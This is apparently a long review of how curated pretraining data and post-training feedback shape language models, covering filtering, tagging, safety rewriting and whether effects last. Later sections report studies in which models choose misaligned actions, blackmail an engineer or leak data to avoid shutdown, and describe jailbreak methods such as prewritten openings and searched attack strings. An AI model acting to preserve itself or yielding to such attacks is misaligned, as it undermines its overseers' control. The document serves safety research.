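The AI labels would cost about $4,600 at a cent each, and the scoring would cost $18,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. About 37 million tokens were scored for each label used in training. People wrote the scoring instructions, compared several formats for them and chose the cut-off, but they labelled none of the pages. With a cut-off of 2, the same scores keep 5.4 trillion tokens (*GneissWeb*, 2025), about four times as many as with the chosen cut-off.

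*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) took some of its labels from judgements people had made for other reasons. It trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents, using only their words and short runs of words. Half the documents were random web pages, and the other half were good examples from a collection of instructions with answers and from highly rated posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Through this classifier, Reddit users' votes influenced which web pages a language model would learn from.

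Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 on a core set of benchmarks when trained on the top 10 percent of documents, compared with 35.7 when the filter's examples of good text came from Wikipedia. Keeping the top 20 percent instead gave 38.7, so the choice of examples mattered more than the cut-off.

People's opinions of a page are evidently a poor guide to its value as training text, at least when benchmarks measure that value. Li and colleagues had 16 people rate 499 pages and found that a filter's agreement with the ratings did not predict how good the models trained on the pages it selected were.

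Labels about pages stay valid as models change, so other teams can reuse them. *GneissWeb* describes a dataset that reuses the DataComp-LM classifier. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the FineWeb-Edu instructions for other languages, adding only a note of the page's language. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) chooses a language model and a prompt using only 50 hand-labelled Romanian texts and 50 translated texts that already had scores. That model then labels the larger set used to train the classifier. Teams can also use stored scores in any number of training runs, whereas in RLHF the reward model has to score new answers in every run.

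### Learning from bad text without imitating it

Removing text also removes whatever a model could have learned from it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared filtering with methods that keep undesirable text in the corpus but discourage the model from writing it. A scorer gives each segment $x^i$ of a document (a sentence or a line of code) a reward $R(x^i)$, which is higher for more desirable text. Training then maximises one of several objectives.

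Filtering uses the ordinary pretraining objective but skips any document whose average reward is at or below a threshold $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Filt}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Conditional training keeps everything and puts a marker $c^i$ in front of each segment, meaning "good" if the reward is at least $t$ and "bad" otherwise:

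$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

The model learns what both kinds of text look like. When people use it, the developer starts its output with the "good" marker.

Unlikelihood training raises the probability of good segments and lowers that of every token in bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\ \sum_{j} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\big)$$

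Here $\alpha$ sets how strongly training pushes against the bad segments. Reward-weighted training learns from every segment, but less from those with low rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RWR}}(x) = \sum_{i} e^{R(x^i)/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

where a smaller $\beta$ makes the differences in weight larger.

A forum post might contain two polite sentences and an insult, with rewards of 0, 0 and −0.9. Its average reward is −0.3, so filtering with a threshold of −0.2 discards the whole post, including the polite sentences. Conditional training keeps all three sentences and marks the insult as bad. Unlikelihood training makes every word of the insult less likely in its context, even the ordinary ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, reward-weighted training gives the insult about 17 percent of the normal weight, so the model still learns to imitate it, but more slowly.

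Korbak and colleagues tried these objectives on models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic text, avoid personal information such as email addresses, and write Python code that follows the language's style guide. The researchers did all the scoring automatically, with a small toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a style checker.

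The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples of the model's writing was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. The same classifier scored the training text and the samples, so the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever that classifier detects.

Conditional training gave the best overall balance between clean output and general ability. Filtering produced even tidier code, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. Reward-weighted training helped only slightly. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little on the other tasks, and its toxicity-task model did very badly on a reading comprehension test.

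The team also tested the more usual order, in which feedback comes last. They took standard models halfway or nine-tenths of the way through pretraining and used the feedback objectives for the remaining tokens. For personal information, the score for undesirable content was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback only in the last tenth. Every run used the same scorer, so the extra feedback required more computing but no extra human labels.

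These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models were tiny, and nobody collected human judgements for the study. The late feedback was also given through supervised training, because the team's attempts at reinforcement learning gave worse results, so the comparison is weak evidence about modern RLHF. Even the best models produced more undesirable text over ten rounds of increasingly hostile prompts, with no sign of levelling off. Tagging did spread, however. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results against toxicity by tagging only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining text.

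### Rewriting harmful text and adding to it

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these methods in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled 10,000 examples from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), and the team used a classifier trained on those labels to filter 600 billion tokens. A language model also scored the pages by following written instructions. Each page was given the higher of its two scores so that the filter would miss fewer harmful pages.

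Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote text that scored from 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm. In one example, the original page shows a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with little more than a caption and an invitation to comment. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and how they were connected to racism. The team used pages that scored 4 or 5 to generate dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved.

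They also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text, so that the tags made up 5 percent of its length. A search procedure can then use the tag to guide the finished model's writing. At each step, it considers several continuations and drops the half after which the model is most likely to produce the tag.

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
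| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | 8.4% |

An attack succeeds when the model complies with a harmful request. After pretraining, all the models had safety training, which at first brought the success rate close to zero. The team then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, which undid much of the safety training in the standard model. The table gives the success rates after this fine-tuning, so it partly measures whether the effects survive later training.

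Training only on the safest text made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. Each later addition helped, but the additions were made in a fixed order, so the table does not show what any of them would do alone. Tagging during pretraining seemed to matter, since about 30 percent of attacks succeeded when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning. On nine general benchmarks, the model trained on unfiltered text averaged 42.8 percent, and the model trained with everything except the tags averaged 42.9 percent.

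In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments to documents without changing the original text. They used Maini and colleagues' classifier to find harmful documents and selected an equal amount of harmless text. A language model then inserted a short first-person comment into each document, from the point of view of an assistant that follows a constitution.

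Six of the researchers wrote 120 reviews of 83 draft comments. They revised an AI judge's instructions about 50 times, until it agreed with roughly 80 percent of their decisions to accept or reject a comment. The judge's scores then guided the instructions for the model that wrote the comments. That model annotated 51.4 million documents, about 430,000 for each human review, in about 13,000 GPU-hours. Three-billion-parameter models trained on the comments throughout pretraining followed the constitution and resisted attacks better than models trained on plain or filtered text.

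Applying six reviewers' judgments at this scale also multiplies their mistakes. If all six missed a fault, nothing led the judge to penalise it, and it could appear in millions of comments.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or drops each page as a whole. Suppose a developer wants a model without medical knowledge, and the corpus contains an article on hydroponic farming that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. The developer must either drop the farming information along with the medical content or keep both. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes a method for filtering individual lines. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens.

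The study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models its budget allowed were too small to show dangerous abilities. It aimed to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

Labelling millions of tokens by hand would be very slow, so Rathi and Radford derived labels from the internal activity of another model. A sparse autoencoder breaks that activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, of which about 600 passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one of them at all and was next to a medical token. The neighbour rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", instead of just the word "catheter". They then trained a small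 classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over their pretraining text.

Pretraining then used the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In a stricter version, called removal, they also replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never saw it. Setting $m_t$ to 0 for every token in a document would have the same effect as dropping the document.

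The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as a model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering. Token filtering worked better than document filtering at every size tested, and both methods became more effective as models grew. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing. Filtering did not hurt their results outside biology and medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

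Token filtering also made it harder to restore the models' medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to recover as one whose medical knowledge had been erased after pretraining by a leading method.

They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other questions no more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. These results are compatible with Maini and colleagues' finding that a model needs to see harmful text, because the tasks differ. A model that has hardly learned medical vocabulary can recognise medicine as unfamiliar, whereas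 toxic text consists mostly of familiar words.

When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by flagging more tokens, though this somewhat reduces the model's general ability. They can also save on labelling, since token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well.

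### What filtering costs

Every filter discards text that a model could have used. The FineWeb-Edu classifier favours history and education and cuts business, law, entertainment and travel. Filtering for educational value also selects for certain ways of writing. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were generally worse than those trained on FineWeb at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

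Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computing, models do best when trained on unfiltered data. They trained models for many passes on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually gave better results. The researchers project that training on the full collection of 240 trillion tokens would start to outperform training on a moderately filtered version at about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far.

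The strictest filter in this experiment kept 2.1 percent of the text, or about 14 million tokens, so it probably did worse partly because the model trained on the same text over and over. The experiment also measured how well models predict ordinary text. A large model that learns from everything on the web presumably also learns to write toxic text, so there is still a case for filtering or tagging undesirable behaviour.

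Classifiers make mistakes that a person would not. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B as a safety scorer, it rated a blog post about sunglasses with a motorised shade 4 out of 5 for harm, giving self-harm and radiation exposure as the reasons. The post had opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck 975 documents that the released safety classifier had rated as severely harmful. Claude confirmed 2.7 percent of them and judged 61 percent to be harmless, including source code and safety data sheets.

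As with AI critiques of answers, most flags are false when the problem is rare. If one page in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90 percent of harmful pages while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest, only about 8 percent of the pages it flags will be harmful. These errors matter more if the developer removes flagged pages, because harmless text is lost. In Minder and colleagues' corpus, a wrongly flagged page only gained an unnecessary comment.

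Style can mislead classifiers too. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the same information. Three educational classifiers, including the one for FineWeb-Edu, accepted roughly 5 to 7 percent of pages that they would have rejected in the original wording. Some of this leniency came from the AI labels. When people scored 100 pages by the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the AI labeller's, which is enough to change many decisions at a cut-off of 3. But these were pages chosen because rewording changed their scores most, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

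Testing a filter properly means pretraining a model on the filtered text. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so each model in the main FineWeb-Edu comparison took about $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. If an H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, that is 2,500 GPU-hours per model, and testing three cut-offs takes more GPU time than scoring the entire corpus did. Smaller tests need less compute, but Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that a filter that beats the alternatives on small models can do worse than them on large ones. Mistakenly leaving text out is at least partly reversible. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train on filtered text first and add the missing subject later, for a version available only to trusted users.

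Some goals cannot be expressed as a label on a document. Nobody can mark a web page as flattering to the user, because flattery depends on who is asking and how good their idea is. Asking a useful follow-up question and admitting doubt at the right moment also depend on the conversation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and whether a text is harmful depends on its context. The same page on virology can help a doctor or an attacker, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that such material is hard to filter well.

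Developers often use filtering to remove content they can recognise in the text itself, and post-training to instil preferences that filtering can't. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automatic filters that removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text. To teach the model its principles, the developers trained a separate copy with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then used that copy as one of two teachers for the final model.

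## Whether the effects of curated pretraining data last through later training

Post-training comes after curation, so it may erase the effects of curation. If it does, a developer that wants an honest or harmless model should put its effort into feedback and curate mainly for knowledge and ability. If the effects last, some of that feedback may be unnecessary. The two may also work best together, in which case cutting one would waste some of the effort put into the other. Testing this is expensive because researchers have to pretrain several models that differ only in their pretraining data and then give them all the same post-training.

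### Documents about how AI systems behave

Web text includes many stories in which an AI lies to people or resists shutdown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn such behaviour from training text about AI. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text each, then midtrained each on another 50 billion tokens.

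One of the four models was pretrained on the unfiltered text. For the second, a filter based on lists of words removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, about 9 percent of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These were invented news articles, research papers, stories and other texts about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI took a harmful action in one model's documents and a safe action in the other's, and both sets explained why it had rejected the alternative.

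The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 measure whether the effect spreads to situations the documents didn't cover.

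| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

These figures are from before post-training. All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Tice and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. In the situations the documents covered, the unfiltered model now chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the model with aligned examples did so 9 percent of the time. The effect of the added documents outlasted this post-training.

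The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous information, whereas the test was about deception and power-seeking. A developer worried about deception would collect feedback on deception, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this test that 1 percent of the pretraining text is worth more than all of post-training. The mismatch between training and test may also explain why the model with aligned examples became slightly worse after post-training.

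Other results are harder to explain. After post-training, the model trained with misaligned examples did better than the unfiltered one, with or without the prompt, though still worse than the model trained with aligned examples. Filtering helped on its own, but adding it to the aligned examples gave about the same result as the examples alone. A developer who uses aligned examples could therefore skip the filter, at least for this purpose.

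The multiple-choice format also limits what the result shows. A model that guessed would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45 and 51 percent may partly reflect small models that could not tell the options apart. The low rates are more informative, because guessing can't produce them. Even so, they only show which of two listed actions a model picks, and it might behave differently when working through a long task with real tools. With the aligned examples, the average score on seven ability benchmarks also fell from 49 to 45 percent, with the largest drops on elementary science questions and everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each model, so some of that drop may be chance.

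### Why adding the documents late worked almost as well

Tice and colleagues also took the unfiltered model from the end of pretraining and added the aligned documents only during midtraining. This required about 500 million synthetic tokens instead of 5.5 billion and captured most of the benefit. They even tried adding the documents after midtraining, in the last 1 percent of the base model's training. Following post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the one that had seen aligned documents throughout. (Both rates are higher than the 9 percent above, presumably because this comparison did not use the same prompt.)

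They don't have a clear explanation, but two are plausible. Text seen later in training tends to affect a model more, because less training follows that could weaken its effect. The model may also need fewer documents than it got. The synthetic documents averaged about 740 tokens, so 500 million tokens spread evenly across the 2,671 situations still provide about 250 documents for each. Another 2,500 documents per situation may add little.

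Each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Midtraining covers only about a tenth of the tokens, so a developer could try several sets of documents on an existing base model with the compute needed for one new pretraining run.

Minder and colleagues, who had added constitution-based comments to web pages, got a different result. They compared a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments throughout pretraining with one trained on them only in midtraining. Both models learned from the same comments and then had the same post-training. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the midtraining version, like the models without comments, favoured learning and creativity.

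Adding the comments in midtraining helped the model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests) at least as well as adding them earlier. A developer who tested only jailbreaks would conclude that the early comments were unnecessary.

The two studies may disagree because their added text differed in how closely it resembled the test. Tice and colleagues' documents showed an AI making the same kind of decision as in the test questions, even for the held-out situations. Minder and colleagues' comments were reactions to ordinary web pages, so the model had to apply the values to a very different kind of problem. Learning to do that may take practice in more contexts. It also seems to depend on scale, since the 19-point gap was only about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the training text. A developer that tested only the smaller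 model might have dropped the early comments.

Introducing safety material at the start of pretraining isn't always best, though. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags that Maini and colleagues had made. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced this material at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. They trained each model only on text rated safe until they introduced the material.

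With ordinary sampling, models that got the material after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining complied with the fewest harmful requests, both before and after instruction training. The base model that saw only safe text complied with the most. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, starting the material at 20 percent gave the best protection. When they used the search procedure that drops continuations likely to lead to a warning tag, the best results on ordinary harmful requests instead came from models that had seen the tags from the start, probably because those models had more time to learn what the tags meant.

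Starting later also means seeing less of the safety material. A model that starts 60 percent of the way through training has 240 billion tokens left, against 600 billion for one that starts at the beginning. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make models safer, so the amount can't explain everything. That is fair, but an experiment with equal amounts, like Minder and colleagues', would be more convincing. Introducing the material early did not seem to reduce ability. Models trained with it from the start averaged 37.2 percent on benchmarks, and models trained without it averaged 36.1 percent.

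### Pretraining text that makes feedback more effective

The puzzling improvement in Tice and colleagues' misaligned model has a possible precedent. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that toxic pretraining text can make toxicity easier to remove later. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. These posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They then gave all the models identical post-training and used an automatic tool to score their writing for toxicity from 0 to 100.

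| Share of 4chan posts | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

The same DPO recipe lowered the toxicity score by 2.5 points for the model pretrained on clean data and by 22 points for the model pretrained with some 4chan posts. When 4chan posts made up 20 percent of the pretraining data, the score after DPO rose again to 29.3, so adding more of them does not always help.

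Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity. Models have to fit in more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept $i$ by its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If the value is 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units along some unrelated concept, and training that suppresses one will damage the other. In a toy model with only four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. In the real models, simple classifiers could also detect toxicity from the internal activity slightly more accurately when pretraining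 had included 4chan.

The benefit of including toxic text depends on correcting the model afterward. Without correction, the model trained with 10 percent 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean one, and both complied with more than 80 percent of harmful requests under a strong automated attack. Bad examples can also do lasting damage if they come late. When Tice and colleagues added misaligned documents near the end of the base model's training, the models were still more misaligned after post-training. So a developer has some reason to keep toxic text in pretraining, but only if it is confident in its post-training.

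Curated text can also determine what a model learns from feedback, by supplying one of the many possible reasons for a preference. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), researchers in an Anthropic programme fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on synthetic documents that attributed such preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics, although the fine-tuning covered none of these subjects.

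They then tried the method on a safety problem in which a model working as a company's email agent finds out that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. They fine-tuned the models on single-turn conversations that followed a written specification, and the earlier documents explained the specification and the reasons behind it. Together, the documents and fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B, far more than either did alone.

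The documents, 41 million tokens in total, also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed. Without them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many fine-tuning conversations to reach the same result, and Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many. When the conversations included written reasoning, the factor for Qwen3-32B fell to 10, and with enough such conversations the advantage disappeared because the model almost stopped misbehaving with or without the documents. So documents and conversations are partly interchangeable, and documents help most when a developer has few conversations. A language model wrote these documents, and synthetic conversations are cheap too, so the experiment doesn't directly measure any saving in human judgements.

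### Safety reflections in both stages

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining and post-training separately. They divided pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier add a note, called a safety reflection, after each one. The note said whether the passage was safe and, if not, what kind of harm it contained. The text ended after an unsafe passage and its note. A model that learns this pattern should check its own writing every few sentences and stop when it finds something harmful.

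They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, with and without reflections, and then fine-tuned them on answers with and without reflections. They tested the models with two attacks. In one, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In the other, a program searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model comply.

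| Reflections used in | Harmful answers, prewritten opening | Harmful answers, added string |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64% | 36% |
| Pretraining only | 65% | 60% |
| Post-training only | 18% | 7% |
| Both stages | 7% | 2% |

Adding reflections only to pretraining did not help, because the ordinary fine-tuning examples contained none and the model stopped writing them. Adding reflections to post-training provided most of the protection, and adding them to pretraining as well removed more than half of the remaining failures. The model with both recognised 91 percent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 percent for the model with reflections only in post-training, although it raised slightly more false alarms.

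Li, Tang and colleagues used only half of their fine-tuning data so that heavy post-training would not hide the effect of pretraining. Their result therefore leaves open whether using the other half would have closed the gap more cheaply than labelling 100 billion tokens. They suggest that larger models might need reflections only in the later part of pretraining, because models with reflections only in post-training improved quickly with size.

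Minder and colleagues also found that their advantage on moral dilemmas depended largely on using post-training answers that came from the same constitution as the comments. Most of the advantage disappeared when they used the original answers from public datasets. The comments in pretraining did have some lasting effect, though. When they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model with comments still cited that article about a fifth as often as usual, while the model without comments never did.

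Even if a developer removes everything harmful from pretraining, a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues demonstrated this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. They counted a statement that drug B leads to heart failure as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but counted telling someone which drug would cause heart failure as harmful. They removed all the harmful text and trained a tiny model on the rest. The model refused direct requests, but after harmless fine-tuning it gave the correct harmful answer 43 percent of the time, because it had learned to reverse the statements.

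Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning close to zero, but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73 to 54 percent. Part of that drop comes from the test itself, which includes questions about side effects that were removed from the model's training data. But a real developer faces the same problem, because patients ask such questions. With reflections, the rate of harmful answers was 2 percent and accuracy stayed at 75 percent. Screening has limits in post-training as well. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

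### Whether models revert to their pretrained behaviour

Many researchers think that post-training changes a model only superficially, mainly because it is so easy to undo. Li, Tang and colleagues cite work in which ten harmful examples were enough to make a safety-trained model comply, and other work suggesting that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. This would explain why attackers benefit from writing those words for the model.

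Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, go further and argue that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, as a stretched spring returns to its original length. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, which is reasonable because good prediction makes good compression possible. A model of limited size has to share its capacity between the pretraining data $D_p$ and the much smaller alignment data $D_a$. If a little new data then disturbs the model, their theorem says that the changes in how well it compresses the two are related by

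$$\frac{\Delta_a}{\Delta_p} \approx \frac{|D_p|}{|D_a|}$$

up to a constant factor. For SmolLM3, the fit to the post-training data would change about 300 times as fast as the fit to everything before.

Ji and colleagues tested two consequences of the idea that models resist alignment. The first is that it should be easier to train a model back towards an earlier stage of fine-tuning than forward to a later one. They found a lower training loss in the backward direction for three Llama models on three datasets, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). To test the second, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples performed better at first, but they got worse faster and ended up below models trained on fewer. The effect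 was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

One important gap in the theorem is that it ignores the order in which the model sees the data. Tice and colleagues found that documents in the last 1 percent of training had almost as much effect as ten times as many spread throughout, so the amount of data can't be the only thing that matters, and post-training comes later still. In their experiments, Ji and colleagues trained their models further on unsafe answers and negative reviews, so a model that became unsafe or negative may simply have learned from the new examples rather than reverted to its earlier behavior. Neutral data would have been a better test of reversion. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on their theory, links reversion mainly to examples that differ sharply from what the aligned model would have written.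 If that is right, a developer can reduce reversion by choosing its fine-tuning data carefully.

Post-training also has large effects on behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people in a large collection of psychology experiments. Newer base models match human behaviour better, but post-training moves models away from it in every area tested, and the gap is growing from one generation to the next. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training changes only style, though even large changes could be easy to reverse.

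*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more limited account of reversion, based on Anthropic's own models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. The researchers think the models fell back on what they had learned about AI in pretraining, including from science fiction, because nearly all their safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests involved using tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had mainly shaped how the model behaves under the name Claude.

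On this account, a developer can either improve the tendencies the model falls back on or fill the gap in post-training. Anthropic tried both. Training a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, before any change to later training. In post-training, about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, but the rate fell to about 3 percent when the answers also explained the values behind the decision. Better post-training data can therefore greatly reduce misaligned behaviour even in a model with unhelpful pretrained tendencies.

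Curated pretraining does not make good behaviour permanent either. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. The models that had seen comments from the start showed no clear advantage on these requests. They did keep their lead on values, although all the models got worse. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2 percent. When Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their best model on harmful answers, it complied with 79.5 percent of harmful requests. The figure was 7 percent when they mixed in a few of the model's original examples and prompted it to begin each answer with a reflection. A company can take such precautions in its own fine-tuning, but it can't impose them on people who download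 the model.

Reinforcement learning is the largest remaining uncertainty. The studies by Tice, Minder, Sam and Li, Tang and their colleagues did not include it in post-training, but developers now use a great deal of it, and an effect that survives SFT and DPO might not survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements from their documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and that the models' behaviour continued to improve. This result is encouraging because their models were much more capable, but the researchers trained a finished base model on the documents. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of text from the beginning of pretraining last as long.

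## Experiments that compare ways of spending a fixed budget

A developer dividing a limited budget between curated text and feedback can apply the economists' rule that the last dollar spent on each should do equal good. Nobody has measured everything needed to apply this rule, but researchers have estimated some of the costs.

### The last dollar on each activity

Suppose a developer buys an amount $c$ of curation at a price of $p_c$ per unit and an amount $f$ of feedback at $p_f$. Let $V(c,f)$ be the quality of the finished model, by whatever standard the developer cares about. If it makes sense to buy some of both, then at the best split

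$$\frac{1}{p_c}\frac{\partial V}{\partial c}=\frac{1}{p_f}\frac{\partial V}{\partial f}$$

The left side is the improvement from spending one more dollar on curation, and the right side is the improvement from spending it on feedback. If the left side is larger, the developer can get a better model for the same budget by moving money from feedback to curation until the two sides match. An activity should get no money if its first dollar would improve the model less than the last dollar spent on the other.

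The average return on a type of work doesn't show whether more of it is worth paying for. Even if removing duplicate and garbled pages is the best use of money a developer ever makes, that doesn't justify paying for a tenth refinement of the filter.

Take an invented example with a budget of 100, where $c$ and $f$ are the amounts of money spent on each activity and

$$V=\sqrt{c}+2\sqrt{f}$$

Because of the square roots, each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The rule then allocates 20 percent of the budget to curation and 80 percent to feedback.

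Reuse changes this. Suppose the developer will train $n$ models on the same curated text but needs new feedback for each one, because preference labels go stale. A dollar of curation now counts $n$ times:

$$\frac{n}{p_c}\frac{\partial V}{\partial c}=\frac{1}{p_f}\frac{\partial V}{\partial f}$$

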